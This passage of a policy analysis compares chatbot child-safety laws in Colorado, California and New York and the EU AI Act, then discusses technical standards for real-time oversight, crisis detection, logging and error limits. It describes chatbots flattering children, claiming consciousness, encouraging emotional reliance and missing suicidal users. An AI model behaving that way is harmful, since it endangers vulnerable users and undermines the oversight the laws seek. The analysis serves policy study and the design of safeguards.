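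These details come from the August draft, which the attorney general's office planned to revise in September. The Department of Law adopted its rules on November 19, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules don't become final until 20 days after publication, and the attorney general has to issue a formal opinion first, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

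A lawsuit by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has also delayed enforcement of Colorado's separate law on automated decisions. According to the firm, the court order concerns that law and not the Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The August draft had at least one problem, because it required the first annual report by July 1, 2027, but also required that report to cover all of 2027.

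### Adam's Law in California

California's governor approved SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. Most of the duties that affect conversations start on July 1, 2027. They apply to operators that let children under 18 use a companion chatbot.

An operator must first either determine which users are children, mainly from age information supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or give every user the protections for children. If it chooses the second option, it may not loosen the default settings described below unless it actually knows that the user is an adult.

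The enacted text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, also requires operators to complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. GovBuddy's summary wrongly describes this assessment as annual. A chatbot that doesn't change substantially needs no new assessment, even if its users change. The law also requires independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for most large operators.

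**A child in crisis.** The operator needs a documented protocol to reduce the risk that the chatbot promotes suicide or self-harm. It has to include a timely referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it has to do at least one of two things:

1. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child about it. The operator doesn't do this if the notice could put the child at risk of serious harm.
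2. Give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent helpline.

The exception for dangerous homes is sensible, and telling the child avoids betraying them with a secret report. However, the operator can always choose the second option, even when a parent is linked and safe to contact. A button that connects to 988 is better than a phone number on the screen, but the child still has to press it.

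The law requires an operator to notify a parent in a narrower case, when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations. This duty applies if the operator hasn't already notified a parent and if doing so is practicable. If an operator relies on the helpline button, parents could therefore receive their first notice after the harm.

The duty also applies only if the operator itself determines that a threat is credible and imminent. If the operator's detector misses the threat, the duty is never triggered, and the word "imminent" raises the same difficulty as in the Tumbler Ridge case. The law sets no deadline for deciding and no limit on how many cases the operator may miss.

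**Time and memory.** By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour per session and two hours a day across the operator's chatbots. Push notifications are off, and so is "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. Only a parent can change these settings, so a child whose parents never link an account keeps the strictest version. This is a clear advantage over alerts that work only for linked accounts.

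No study has established that one hour is the right limit, but it can be compared with the conversation lengths researchers have tested. If a child and a chatbot complete an exchange every two minutes, they send 60 messages in an hour and 120 in a day. Moore and colleagues measured worse replies to suicidal users after adding 350 earlier messages, far more than a single session would contain at that rate.

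But for users aged 16 and 17, the law doesn't count a stored conversation as persistent memory if the child can choose to continue it and the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old who returns to the same conversation every day would pass 350 messages on the third day. The daily limit would shorten each visit but not the conversation the chatbot's model has to process.

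The law has a partial remedy. For these older children, an operator may turn memory on by default only if it has effective controls against the gradual weakening of its safeguards. The law's examples include limits on conversations with many turns. Its definition of memory also excludes information needed for the child's safety, which leaves room for a monitor with a longer memory than the chatbot's. After a crisis notice or serious self-harm, the operator must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years.

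**Conduct to prevent.** The operator has to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of conduct towards children. The chatbot should not:

- encourage self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others
- try to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device
- engage in obscene or sexually abusive material with the child, or depict the child or anyone else in it
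- discourage the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about a health or safety concern
- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to come back often
- claim to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human
- express romantic interest, or claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flatter the child out of proportion to the context
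- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- help the child hide their use or get around parental controls
- show advertising in the chat that breaks the law's rules on advertising to children.

The list goes well beyond suicide and covers much of what the lonely user's chatbot was doing. Some items are much easier to enforce with software than others. A claim to be conscious is visible in a single reply, but encouragement to rely on the chatbot may be visible only over many. A classifier needs information about what the child did to earn praise before it can judge whether the praise is out of proportion.

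The law also requires periodic reminders that the chatbot is an AI, but doesn't set an interval. It doesn't prevent the chatbot from giving a child suitable information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue over the crisis protocol, the default settings or the listed conduct. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

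Adam's Law removes California's earlier duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors, and doesn't delay their removal. New California laws usually take effect on January 1, and if this one does, the old rules for minors will end six months before the new ones begin. The general duty to have a suicide protocol remains in force throughout, for adults as well as children.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

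New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second chatbot law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to generative AI systems that converse in ordinary language and give "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not they are sold as companions. Customer service, research tools and internal business systems are exempt under certain conditions. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) advises health-care providers to check whether the law covers the chatbots they offer to patients.

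The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". An operator may provide them only to a user who isn't known to be a minor and whose age it has checked by an approved method. Simply claiming to be an adult isn't enough, so adults get the children's version until they have shown their age. At least one method offered must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) explains that the age checks build on an earlier New York law about social media feeds.

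Both states prohibit sexual material, the promotion of self-harm and encouragement to keep secrets. New York is stricter on ordinary conversation:

| Conduct towards a child | Adam's Law (California) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | No excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Relationship | No romantic interest or claim to a special relationship | No suggestion of any personal or professional relationship, or of authority |
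| Opinions | Not listed | No output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion |
| Questions about feelings | Not listed | None that go beyond a direct response to the user |
| Use of earlier personal information | Off by default, except for safety and some settings | None older than 12 hours or from an earlier session |

California's law mostly requires reasonable measures, so an operator can defend itself by showing that it had a good process. New York's law instead treats a feature as unsafe if it produces a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected reply might make an operator liable.

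The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't settle whether each prohibited reply counts separately. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day to children in New York and flatters the child in one reply out of 10,000. If a court counted each of those ten replies as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 for one day. A court might instead treat the feature as one violation.

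The law also doesn't define flattery. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be flattery, or it could be what a frightened child needs to hear. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined and could be difficult to enforce, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Tech:NYC, an industry group, also criticised the "vague language" and argued that the law could cut children off from tools that help them learn, as Khaleej Times reports in *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media called it the country's strongest law on children's AI safety, which could be true even if its language is vague.

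New York's rule on earlier information could interfere with crisis detection. Hochul said chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The text restricts using that information, not storing it, but a chatbot that can't use it may miss warning signs. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that he plans to kill himself. On Thursday, in a new session, he asks for help with a farewell letter for a short story. California's law lets the operator take Monday's message into account, because its definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety. New York's rule has no such exception, so OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs into later conversations, might be unlawful for this user.

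An operator could argue against that reading. A separate monitor that alerts a reviewer may not count as a feature of the companion. New York's first law also requires companion operators to detect suicidal thoughts, and the new one expressly leaves it in place. Still, it would be strange for a child safety law to depend on these arguments, and the attorney general could settle the question with a rule.

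The restriction on emotional questions raises a similar problem. Clinicians found that chatbots often detect a possible suicide risk but fail to ask about it. If a child writes only that he can't sleep and has given away his games, the best reply may be to ask directly whether he is thinking about suicide. A court would probably accept that question as a response to what he wrote, but a cautious operator might have the chatbot show only a helpline number.

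### Federal law and the European Union

The Associated Press reported that Congress had done little to regulate AI when New York's governor signed the law, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it. But states can sue an operator over a chatbot's conversations even where no chatbot law applies. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under general consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

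The European Union's AI Act addresses some of the same issues in more general terms. Article 50 requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

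The lonely user's chatbot might violate Article 5, but someone would have to show that it distorted her decisions and was at least likely to cause significant harm. That is much harder than showing that it claimed to be conscious. Neither article requires an operator to detect suicidal thoughts or refer anyone to a crisis line.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, including by overriding or stopping them. This category includes some systems used in hiring, education and credit, but usually not ordinary companion chatbots. Even when a chatbot is high-risk, the article doesn't require a person to follow each conversation. These duties have not yet taken effect.

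### Which duties can be measured

| Law | Trigger | Required action | Enforcer | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law (in force) | Start of a session, long use, or signs of suicidal thinking | AI notice; crisis referral | Attorney general | Notice every 3 hours |
| Oregon (January 1, 2027) | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | Referral to 988, then further intervention | Injured users, through lawsuits | None for detection; break reminder for minors every 3 hours |
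| Colorado (January 1, 2027; details from the August draft) | Signs of suicide or self-harm risk, with escalation if repeated or severe | Crisis protocol; yearly report with the share of correct referrals | Attorney general | None for detection; AI notice every 3 hours, unless always visible |
| California, Adam's Law (July 1, 2027) | Credible and imminent threat to a child | Notice to a linked parent, or direct connection to a helpline | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | None for detection; default limits of 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day |
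| New York, second law (January 1, 2027) | User is a known minor or hasn't passed an age check | No unsafe features | Attorney general | No personal information older than 12 hours |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Interaction with an AI system | Disclosure; no harmful manipulation | Mainly national authorities | None |

A tester with a clock and a test account could check nearly every number in the last column, for example by opening a child's account in California, talking for an hour and seeing whether the session ends. But none of these laws sets a maximum for missed cases or false alarms in crisis detection. A tester who found that a detector misses 15% of suicidal users would have no legal limit to compare that figure with.

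Colorado comes closest, since its draft would make operators calculate the share of their referrals that are correct. But an operator that reports 8% would meet the reporting duty as fully as one that reports 75%. New York's second law appears to set the strictest level, zero unsafe outputs, but two testers who disagree about what counts as flattery would count different numbers of unsafe outputs in the same conversation.

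## Which technical standards exist, and who could write the missing one?

A technical standard could supply the numbers that these laws leave out, such as the largest share of suicidal users that a detector may miss. Many AI standards already exist. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, the main international committee on AI had published 44 documents by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. Its European counterpart had published 18 and was working on 35 more. None of the major documents on the list mentions chatbots or suicide in its title.

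The table shows the nearest ones, with their status in July. It also includes VERA-MH, the test with simulated suicidal users.

| Document | What it governs | Status | What it requires in a live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | An organisation | Published | Nothing specific |
| EN 18286, quality management under the EU AI Act | An organisation | Published | Nothing specific |
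| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | A product | In preparation | A record of events |
| Draft EN 18229-1, logging | A product | In preparation | An automatic record of events |
| Draft EN 18229-2, transparency | A product and its instructions | In preparation | Probably nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | A product and its overseers | In preparation | Nothing, because it only gives guidance |
| Draft EN 18229-3, human oversight | A product and its overseers | In preparation | Human oversight in general |
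| VERA-MH | A test | In use | Nothing, because it scores simulated conversations |

### What the existing standards cover

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish many AI standards jointly. Their *Information technology* (2023), usually known as ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. A chatbot operator could manage all of these well and still run a detector that misses half of its suicidal users.

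EN 18286 does a similar job for companies that have to comply with the EU AI Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists documentation, resources and the responsibilities of managers and staff among the standard's subjects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework with four functions, according to Kandikatla and Radeljić: govern, map, measure and manage. An operator that follows it still has to decide what to measure and which result is good enough. Kandikatla and Radeljić also mention the P7000 standards from IEEE, an engineers' association, which translate ethical principles into design practices and so deal more directly with the product.

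The logging standards cover the last of the four steps in real-time oversight. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, describes ISO/IEC 24970 as requirements for logging events in AI systems. Voting on the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage.

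The European version comes from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from May 2026, would require an AI system to record events automatically throughout its life. An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a chatbot's log could record that the crisis protocol should have shown a helpline number but didn't. However, the system can record that omission only if something triggered the protocol. If a detector gives a suicidal message a score of 0.15, too low to trigger the protocol, the log will show an ordinary message.

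The draft also links how long logs are kept to the kind of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the logs have to last until somebody can identify it and trace its cause. After a suicide that could take months, so the rule would conflict with the short retention periods that protect privacy. Most of the draft's examples of events are sensor readings, falling accuracy, changes in security status and the like, so an operator would have to work out the equivalents in a conversation.

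Part 2, on transparency, supports the part of the AI Act about informing "deployers", the organisations that use a system. It does not support the separate duty to tell people that they are chatting with an AI.

Part 3, on human oversight, comes closest to what chatbots need. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has clauses on several problems that chatbot operators already face:

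| Clause in the draft | Similar problem for a chatbot operator |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | A reviewer takes an hour, while the user and the chatbot complete 30 exchanges |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Nobody can approve replies that appear within seconds |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A flag has to reach someone who is allowed to act |
| Overload and conflict | Eleven of every twelve alarms may be false |
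| Testing for automation bias | Reviewers may simply confirm the software's verdict |
| Safe state transition | Silence or a refusal can hurt a person in distress |

The last of these is the hardest to transfer, because a conversation has no equivalent of a machine's safe stop. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, gives the draft's scope as AI systems in any sector. A document that must suit both recruitment tools and border-control systems is unlikely to set a limit on how many suicidal messages a chatbot may miss.

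Operators may also treat such clauses as a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) accepts that a checklist would be a straightforward way to show compliance, but warns that it may not reduce risk effectively. It also questions whether anyone could write an exhaustive list, since requirements could go into endless detail about an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

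### Most chatbots may fall outside the European drafts

The European drafts support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the human oversight duty applies from December 2, 2027 for one group of these systems and from August 2, 2028 for the other.

The first group consists of listed uses. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Companionship isn't on the list. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, classification depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose, so a general chatbot could fall outside this group even if many people use it for emotional support.

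The second group covers certain products regulated by other EU safety laws, including toys and medical devices. A chatbot inside a talking toy might count as high-risk while the same model in a phone app doesn't. The lonely user's companion probably wouldn't count as high-risk either, so its operator could ignore all three parts of the European framework without breaking the AI Act.

### Who could write a standard for conversations

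Six kinds of body could write the missing standard. The ratings below are judgements, and some rest on better evidence than others.

| Possible author | Speed | Expertise | Openness to affected people | Cost of taking part | Risk of capture by operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International and European standards bodies | Slow | Good on engineering and management | Low during drafting | High, mainly in time | Fairly high |
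| National institutes such as NIST | Medium | Good on measurement | Medium | Low for written comments | Medium |
| Regulators | Fast | Mixed, but they may be able to demand data | High if they hold hearings | Low | Medium |
| Legislatures | Fast to start, slow to revise | Weak on technical detail | High | Low to comment, high to lobby | Medium |
| Clinical professions | Uncertain | Good on crises, weak on software | Medium | Medium | Low, unless operators pay them |
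| Industry consortia | Probably fastest | Best access to real conversations | Low | High for outsiders | High |

European standards take six years on average. The Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The draft of EN 18229-1, a European standard, was due out for comment by February 2025 but didn't appear until May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027. International standards can be slow too. Work on ISO/IEC 42105 began in August 2023, according to DIN. The draft appeared 27 months later, and the standard was still in preparation in July 2026.

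Regulators can move much faster. Colorado adopted its chatbot rules less than six months after the governor signed the act behind them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, didn't wait for the European committee to finish the harmonised standards. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) gives companies practical recommendations until the standards are ready, and the agency plans to update it as they develop. When regulators act early, though, companies may have to redo the work. In December 2025, the guideline still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which has since become three.

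A legislature can also act quickly, but it must pass another law to correct a mistake. That matters for a detection threshold, because an operator may replace its model several times before lawmakers return to the subject.

Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC can speed up their work on AI by skipping the final vote on a standard if the response to the public draft is positive. They then address the comments in the next version of the standard. They call the measure exceptional and temporary, but the law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned it could undermine consensus. If the fast track applies to the human oversight draft, a bereaved parent could point out a serious gap during the comment period and still see the standard published without a fix.

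**Openness and cost.** The German comment period for that draft ran from August 7 to October 7, 2026, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy. The draft of ISO/IEC 42105 costs at least €74.40, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), so buying both to compare them would cost about €180. BSI invites people to read and comment on the European draft through its website. The page lists only four comments, though the document could shape how people oversee AI across Europe.

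Outsiders also can't easily find out why a committee made a decision. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, notes that ongoing projects are confidential. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, quotes the Commission as saying that JTC 21's minutes and list of participants circulate among the participants. The Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons not to share the minutes more widely.

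The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it took no position on minutes or lists of participants. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter from the European Ombudsman, calls this a significant issue because harmonised standards are part of EU law. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

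The committees are open to some groups other than companies. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes ETUC taking part in a four-day JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen. But people who have been through a crisis with a chatbot have no similar organisation to represent them. Luxembourg's status list offers a place on its national AI commission to "market players", a term that wouldn't encourage many people with that experience to apply.

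**Industry capture.** The complaint that prompted the European Ombudsman's inquiry also questioned the mix of experts in JTC 21. The complaint doesn't prove that companies control the committee, which would require evidence of who attends and whose proposals succeed. But companies have a clear incentive to influence it, and a large operator can pay an employee to attend meetings for three years, which few families could afford.

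An industry consortium would face a worse version of the same problem. Ambrose nevertheless makes a good argument for industry standards and best practices for self-regulation. US states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, and she warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Operators could agree on one national standard without waiting for 50 legislatures, and they have the conversations needed to test it. But they may choose a test they can pass, and developers already produce most of the published evidence on their own guardrails.

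No single group has all the knowledge needed to write the standard. Few clinicians could specify how to check a reply token by token, and a measurement institute could design a fair test but might not know which reply is best. Neither has a special claim to decide how to balance privacy against the risk of missing cases.

Splitting the work would probably produce a better standard than giving it all to one body. Clinicians could define good and bad responses, and a measurement institute could turn those definitions into a test. A regulator would set the acceptable error rates after public hearings. Operators would have to supply data but wouldn't get a vote. The regulator would also need to pay some users and families for their time, because even with free admission, some couldn't take a week off work to attend.

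California has considered a broader version of this idea. Under the June version of a bill, SB 813, a commission of business, academic, civil society, worker and state representatives would write AI standards and review them at least once a year (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026). The commission would have no seat reserved for a clinician.

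### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard published by a committee is voluntary until a law, a customer, an insurer or a court attaches consequences to it.

The most direct way is for a law to cite the standard. Oregon's lawmakers, for example, could define the "evidence-based methods" in their chatbot law as those that meet a named standard, so operators would know which methods to use. Lawmakers would have to choose between citing a specific edition and citing whichever is the latest. If they cite the 2028 edition, the law may still require its methods in 2035. If they cite the latest edition, a private committee can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

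The EU uses a less direct method called the presumption of conformity:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that match particular requirements of a law. For the AI Act, European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy among the subjects.
2. JTC 21 writes the drafts, and the national standards bodies comment on them.
3. The Commission reviews the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
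4. A company that follows the standard can then presume that it meets the matching legal requirements.

A company may use a different method, but it must then show that this method satisfies the law. Authorities can still challenge a company that followed the standard, although doing so is harder. Most companies will therefore have good reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary.

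This gives the people who write standards a lot of influence, even over when a law applies. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen justified the proposed delay by the need to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready first. The Commission could instead issue its own "common specifications". The Ombudsman has asked whether the Commission would do so if a standard proved deficient, and whether it has the in-house expertise to notice.

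The AI Act does not require most chatbots to detect a crisis, so a harmonised standard for crisis detection could not give their providers a presumption of conformity. The EU would first have to create that duty.

Customers can impose a standard without any law. A school district that buys a tutoring chatbot could require the supplier to meet a standard for crisis responses and to report test results every term. If enough districts used the same contract, suppliers would probably build the protection into every version. But contracts like this cover only chatbots that an institution buys, so they wouldn't protect a teenager who downloads a companion app at home.

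Insurance could reach those apps. Suppose an insurer thinks an operator has a 2% chance each year of facing a $10 million claim over a suicide. The expected cost is $200,000 a year. If meeting a standard halved that risk, the insurer could reduce the premium by up to $100,000, and the operator would have a financial reason to comply as long as compliance cost less than the reduction. But the insurer would need evidence that the standard lowers the risk, which the existing studies don't provide. Insurers also pay for claims rather than harm, so an operator whose detector mostly misses people whose families never sue would look like a good risk.

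A standard can matter in court even if no law cites it. In a US negligence case, the question is usually whether the company took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence of what that involves, though courts can still find that following it wasn't enough. Adam Raine's parents allege that there were more than 20 self-harm flags a week by April 2025. If a standard in early 2025 had required human review after three such flags in a week, they could have compared OpenAI's conduct with a definite rule, and OpenAI would have known in advance what others expected of it. SB 813's June version would have left room for this kind of argument, because it said only that failing to follow one of the commission's standards could not be the sole ground for liability.

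### The case for and against safe harbours

A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions, goes further than any of these. For example, a state could bar lawsuits over a missed suicidal message if the operator's detector met a named standard. The EU's presumption of conformity is weaker because it concerns compliance with the AI Act and doesn't by itself prevent an injured person from claiming compensation.

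Operators can fairly complain that the present laws, especially New York's second one, don't specify what counts as doing enough. A safe harbour would give them less reason to block every difficult subject or exclude minors.

It could also encourage operators to look for their own mistakes. An operator's lawyers might advise against a search for missed cases like the one in the Ash study, because its results could become evidence in a lawsuit. Encouraging such searches seems to be the best reason for a safe harbour, because nobody can improve a detector without knowing which cases it misses.

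But a safe harbour can turn a minimum into a target. Suppose the standard requires a detector to find 85% of suicidal users, and 1,000 such users contact the chatbot each year. A detector that just meets the standard misses 150 of them. One that finds 95% misses 50, but costs another $1 million a year. Without a safe harbour, the company might pay for the better detector partly to avoid being sued over the other 100 users. If meeting the 85% minimum fully protected it from such lawsuits, it would no longer have that reason.

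The wording of the conditions matters even more. If the law had protected any operator that gave suicidal users a helpline number, OpenAI could have cited the referrals it says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine. His parents might then have lost their case without a court examining why the company did nothing else. A checklist would make such a loss especially likely, since an operator can document every item on it and still respond badly. A badly written condition would harm families, and operators may have helped to write it.

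The evidence isn't yet strong enough to justify full protection. Nobody has shown that meeting a particular detection rate or following a particular protocol leaves users better off, so lawmakers would be taking away a family's right to sue in return for an unknown benefit. A narrower protection would be easier to defend. The law could bar regulators from fining an operator for missed cases that it found and reported itself, if it fixed the problem within a set time. Injured users could still sue. The protection would end if the operator knew its response was failing and carried on, which is what the Raine family alleges.

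## What would a standard for real-time oversight need to specify?

A standard could fill the gaps in the state laws with two kinds of rule. A process rule requires the operator to take specific steps, such as employing trained reviewers. A performance rule sets a required result, such as missing fewer than 1% of suicidal users, and lets the operator choose the method. The table gives examples of both, with invented numbers, for the matters a standard would have to settle.

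| Matter to settle | Process rule | Performance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The operator assesses the risk of its chatbot | Not applicable |
| Definitions of harm | Clinicians approve each definition | Trained raters agree to a set degree |
| Missed cases | The operator searches for cases its system missed | The system misses fewer than 1% |
| False positives | The operator reviews complaints about wrong flags | The system flags fewer than 5% of difficult harmless conversations |
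| Speed | The operator sets its own targets | Reviewers decide 95% of urgent cases within 15 minutes |
| Response | A written plan matches responses to severity | The planned response follows in 99% of test cases |
| Human decisions | A reviewer with authority to act is always on duty | Reviewers decide 90% of planted test cases correctly |
| Records | The operator logs every decision | An investigator can reconstruct 99% of sampled decisions |
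| Appeals | Users can appeal to a person | 95% of users get an answer within a week |
| Incident reports | The operator has a reporting procedure | The regulator gets a first report within 72 hours |
| Updates | The operator assesses the risks of each update | The updated system passes the tests again |

### Process or performance

Process rules are easy to check, since an inspector can read a protocol in an afternoon. They also work for harms that nobody can yet measure reliably, such as emotional dependence. But an operator can follow every rule and still fail to protect its users. If the Raine family's figures are right, OpenAI might have met a rule that required it only to run detection software and refer users to help.

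A performance rule requires the operator to show that its system works and lets it adopt a better method without waiting for a committee to revise the standard. But somebody has to define the harm exactly and collect enough test cases, and operators will concentrate on whatever the test measures. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a similar trade-off among guardrails, which can offer broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement over a limited area.

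Britain recently faced this choice with other detectors. The Online Safety Act provides for the regulator, Ofcom, to make platforms use accredited technology to find terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* offered two ways to accredit a tool. One was an audit of its technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, and the other added independent performance tests. On May 8, 2026, Ofcom backed the audit and rejected compulsory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government is considering the advice, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The "minimum standard of accuracy" may therefore not include a compulsory accuracy test.

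The legal obstacle should be smaller for chatbots, because a tester can lawfully write a suicidal message but generally can't handle images of child abuse. The technical obstacle may not be smaller. Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* includes the objection that terrorist content is hard to identify because it lacks standardised definitions and has to be reviewed in context. Manipulation and dependence are hard to identify for the same reasons.

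A mixed standard could set performance limits for harms that are easy to define and common enough to test, such as direct statements of suicidal intent, and use process rules for the rest. It would also need to require operators to look for unexpected failures, since a performance test contains only the cases its writers thought of. Failures operators find could then become new test cases.

### Which chatbots and which harms

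A standard could cover only chatbots sold as companions, so that a parcel service wouldn't have to pay for suicide detection in its chatbot. But people confide in general chatbots too, and an operator could avoid the standard by no longer advertising its chatbot as a companion.

A standard should probably cover every chatbot that holds open-ended conversations with the public and vary the duties with the risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić take this approach in their SMART+ framework, which sorts AI systems into three levels according to their influence and the consequences of their decisions. High-risk systems need every control at its strictest, medium-risk systems need the essential ones, and low-risk systems need little more than a basic risk assessment. The framework calls for developers to specify thresholds, acceptable risks and points for human intervention, but it doesn't supply the numbers,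 so a standard that adopted the three levels would have to add them. The standard should also assign the levels itself, since an operator could save money by putting its own chatbot in the lowest.

The standard should specify which settings a test result applies to. Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy* describes sorting tools into categories by the content they look for and the setting where platforms would use them. A detector that did well in a mental health app, where users write openly about their feelings, could do badly in a homework app.

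A definition of harm is only useful in a test if trained raters apply it consistently. "Encourages dependence" is probably too vague, but raters could easily check whether a chatbot "tells the user that her friends don't understand her". This narrow wording would miss the many other ways a chatbot could discourage friendships. The standard could therefore use narrow definitions in its tests and also require a process for looking for other forms of the same harm.

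*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) includes a procedure for checking whether reviewers agree. Two reviewers independently label each item as safe or risky, without knowing what the system decided. If their agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.6, they discuss the criteria and label the items again. The correction matters a lot when harm is rare. Suppose each reviewer marks 10 of 100 conversations as harmful, and they give the same label to 90 of the 100. Two people guessing at those rates would agree on 82, so the corrected agreement is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is below the threshold even though the reviewers agreed on 90% of the conversations.

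Catapang excludes items from the main analysis if the reviewers still can't agree on them, and reports those items separately. A standard should also require separate reporting, because dropping the disputed cases makes the test easier.

### Limits on errors and delays

Any limit on errors should apply to the whole system rather than to one component. The mental health chatbot Ash would have failed a limit on its classifier alone, even though its components worked well together, and the company might then have spent money on the wrong part.

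The standard must also set separate limits for each action an alarm can trigger, allowing far fewer false alarms for a call to the police than for a helpline notice.

A standard would need to specify who sets the thresholds. Catapang argues that nobody can prescribe universal values, because the right threshold depends on the setting and on how much risk an organisation accepts. He also admits that organisations might set lenient thresholds so that the system never blocks anything, so he wants them to register their thresholds before the analysis and have someone independent review them. For suicidal users, common minimum values seem better, since a user's safety shouldn't depend on how much risk the operator accepts. Operators could still set stricter ones.

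Averages are a poor basis for such limits. In one of Catapang's examples, a customer-support chatbot must keep its average toxicity score below 0.05 on a set of test prompts. A hundred replies would pass if 99 scored 0.04 and one scored 1.0. Average delays can mislead in the same way. If reviewers decide 95 urgent cases in 5 minutes each and leave five waiting for 10 hours, the average is about 35 minutes, which sounds acceptable. A standard should limit the delay for nearly all cases and set a maximum for the rest.

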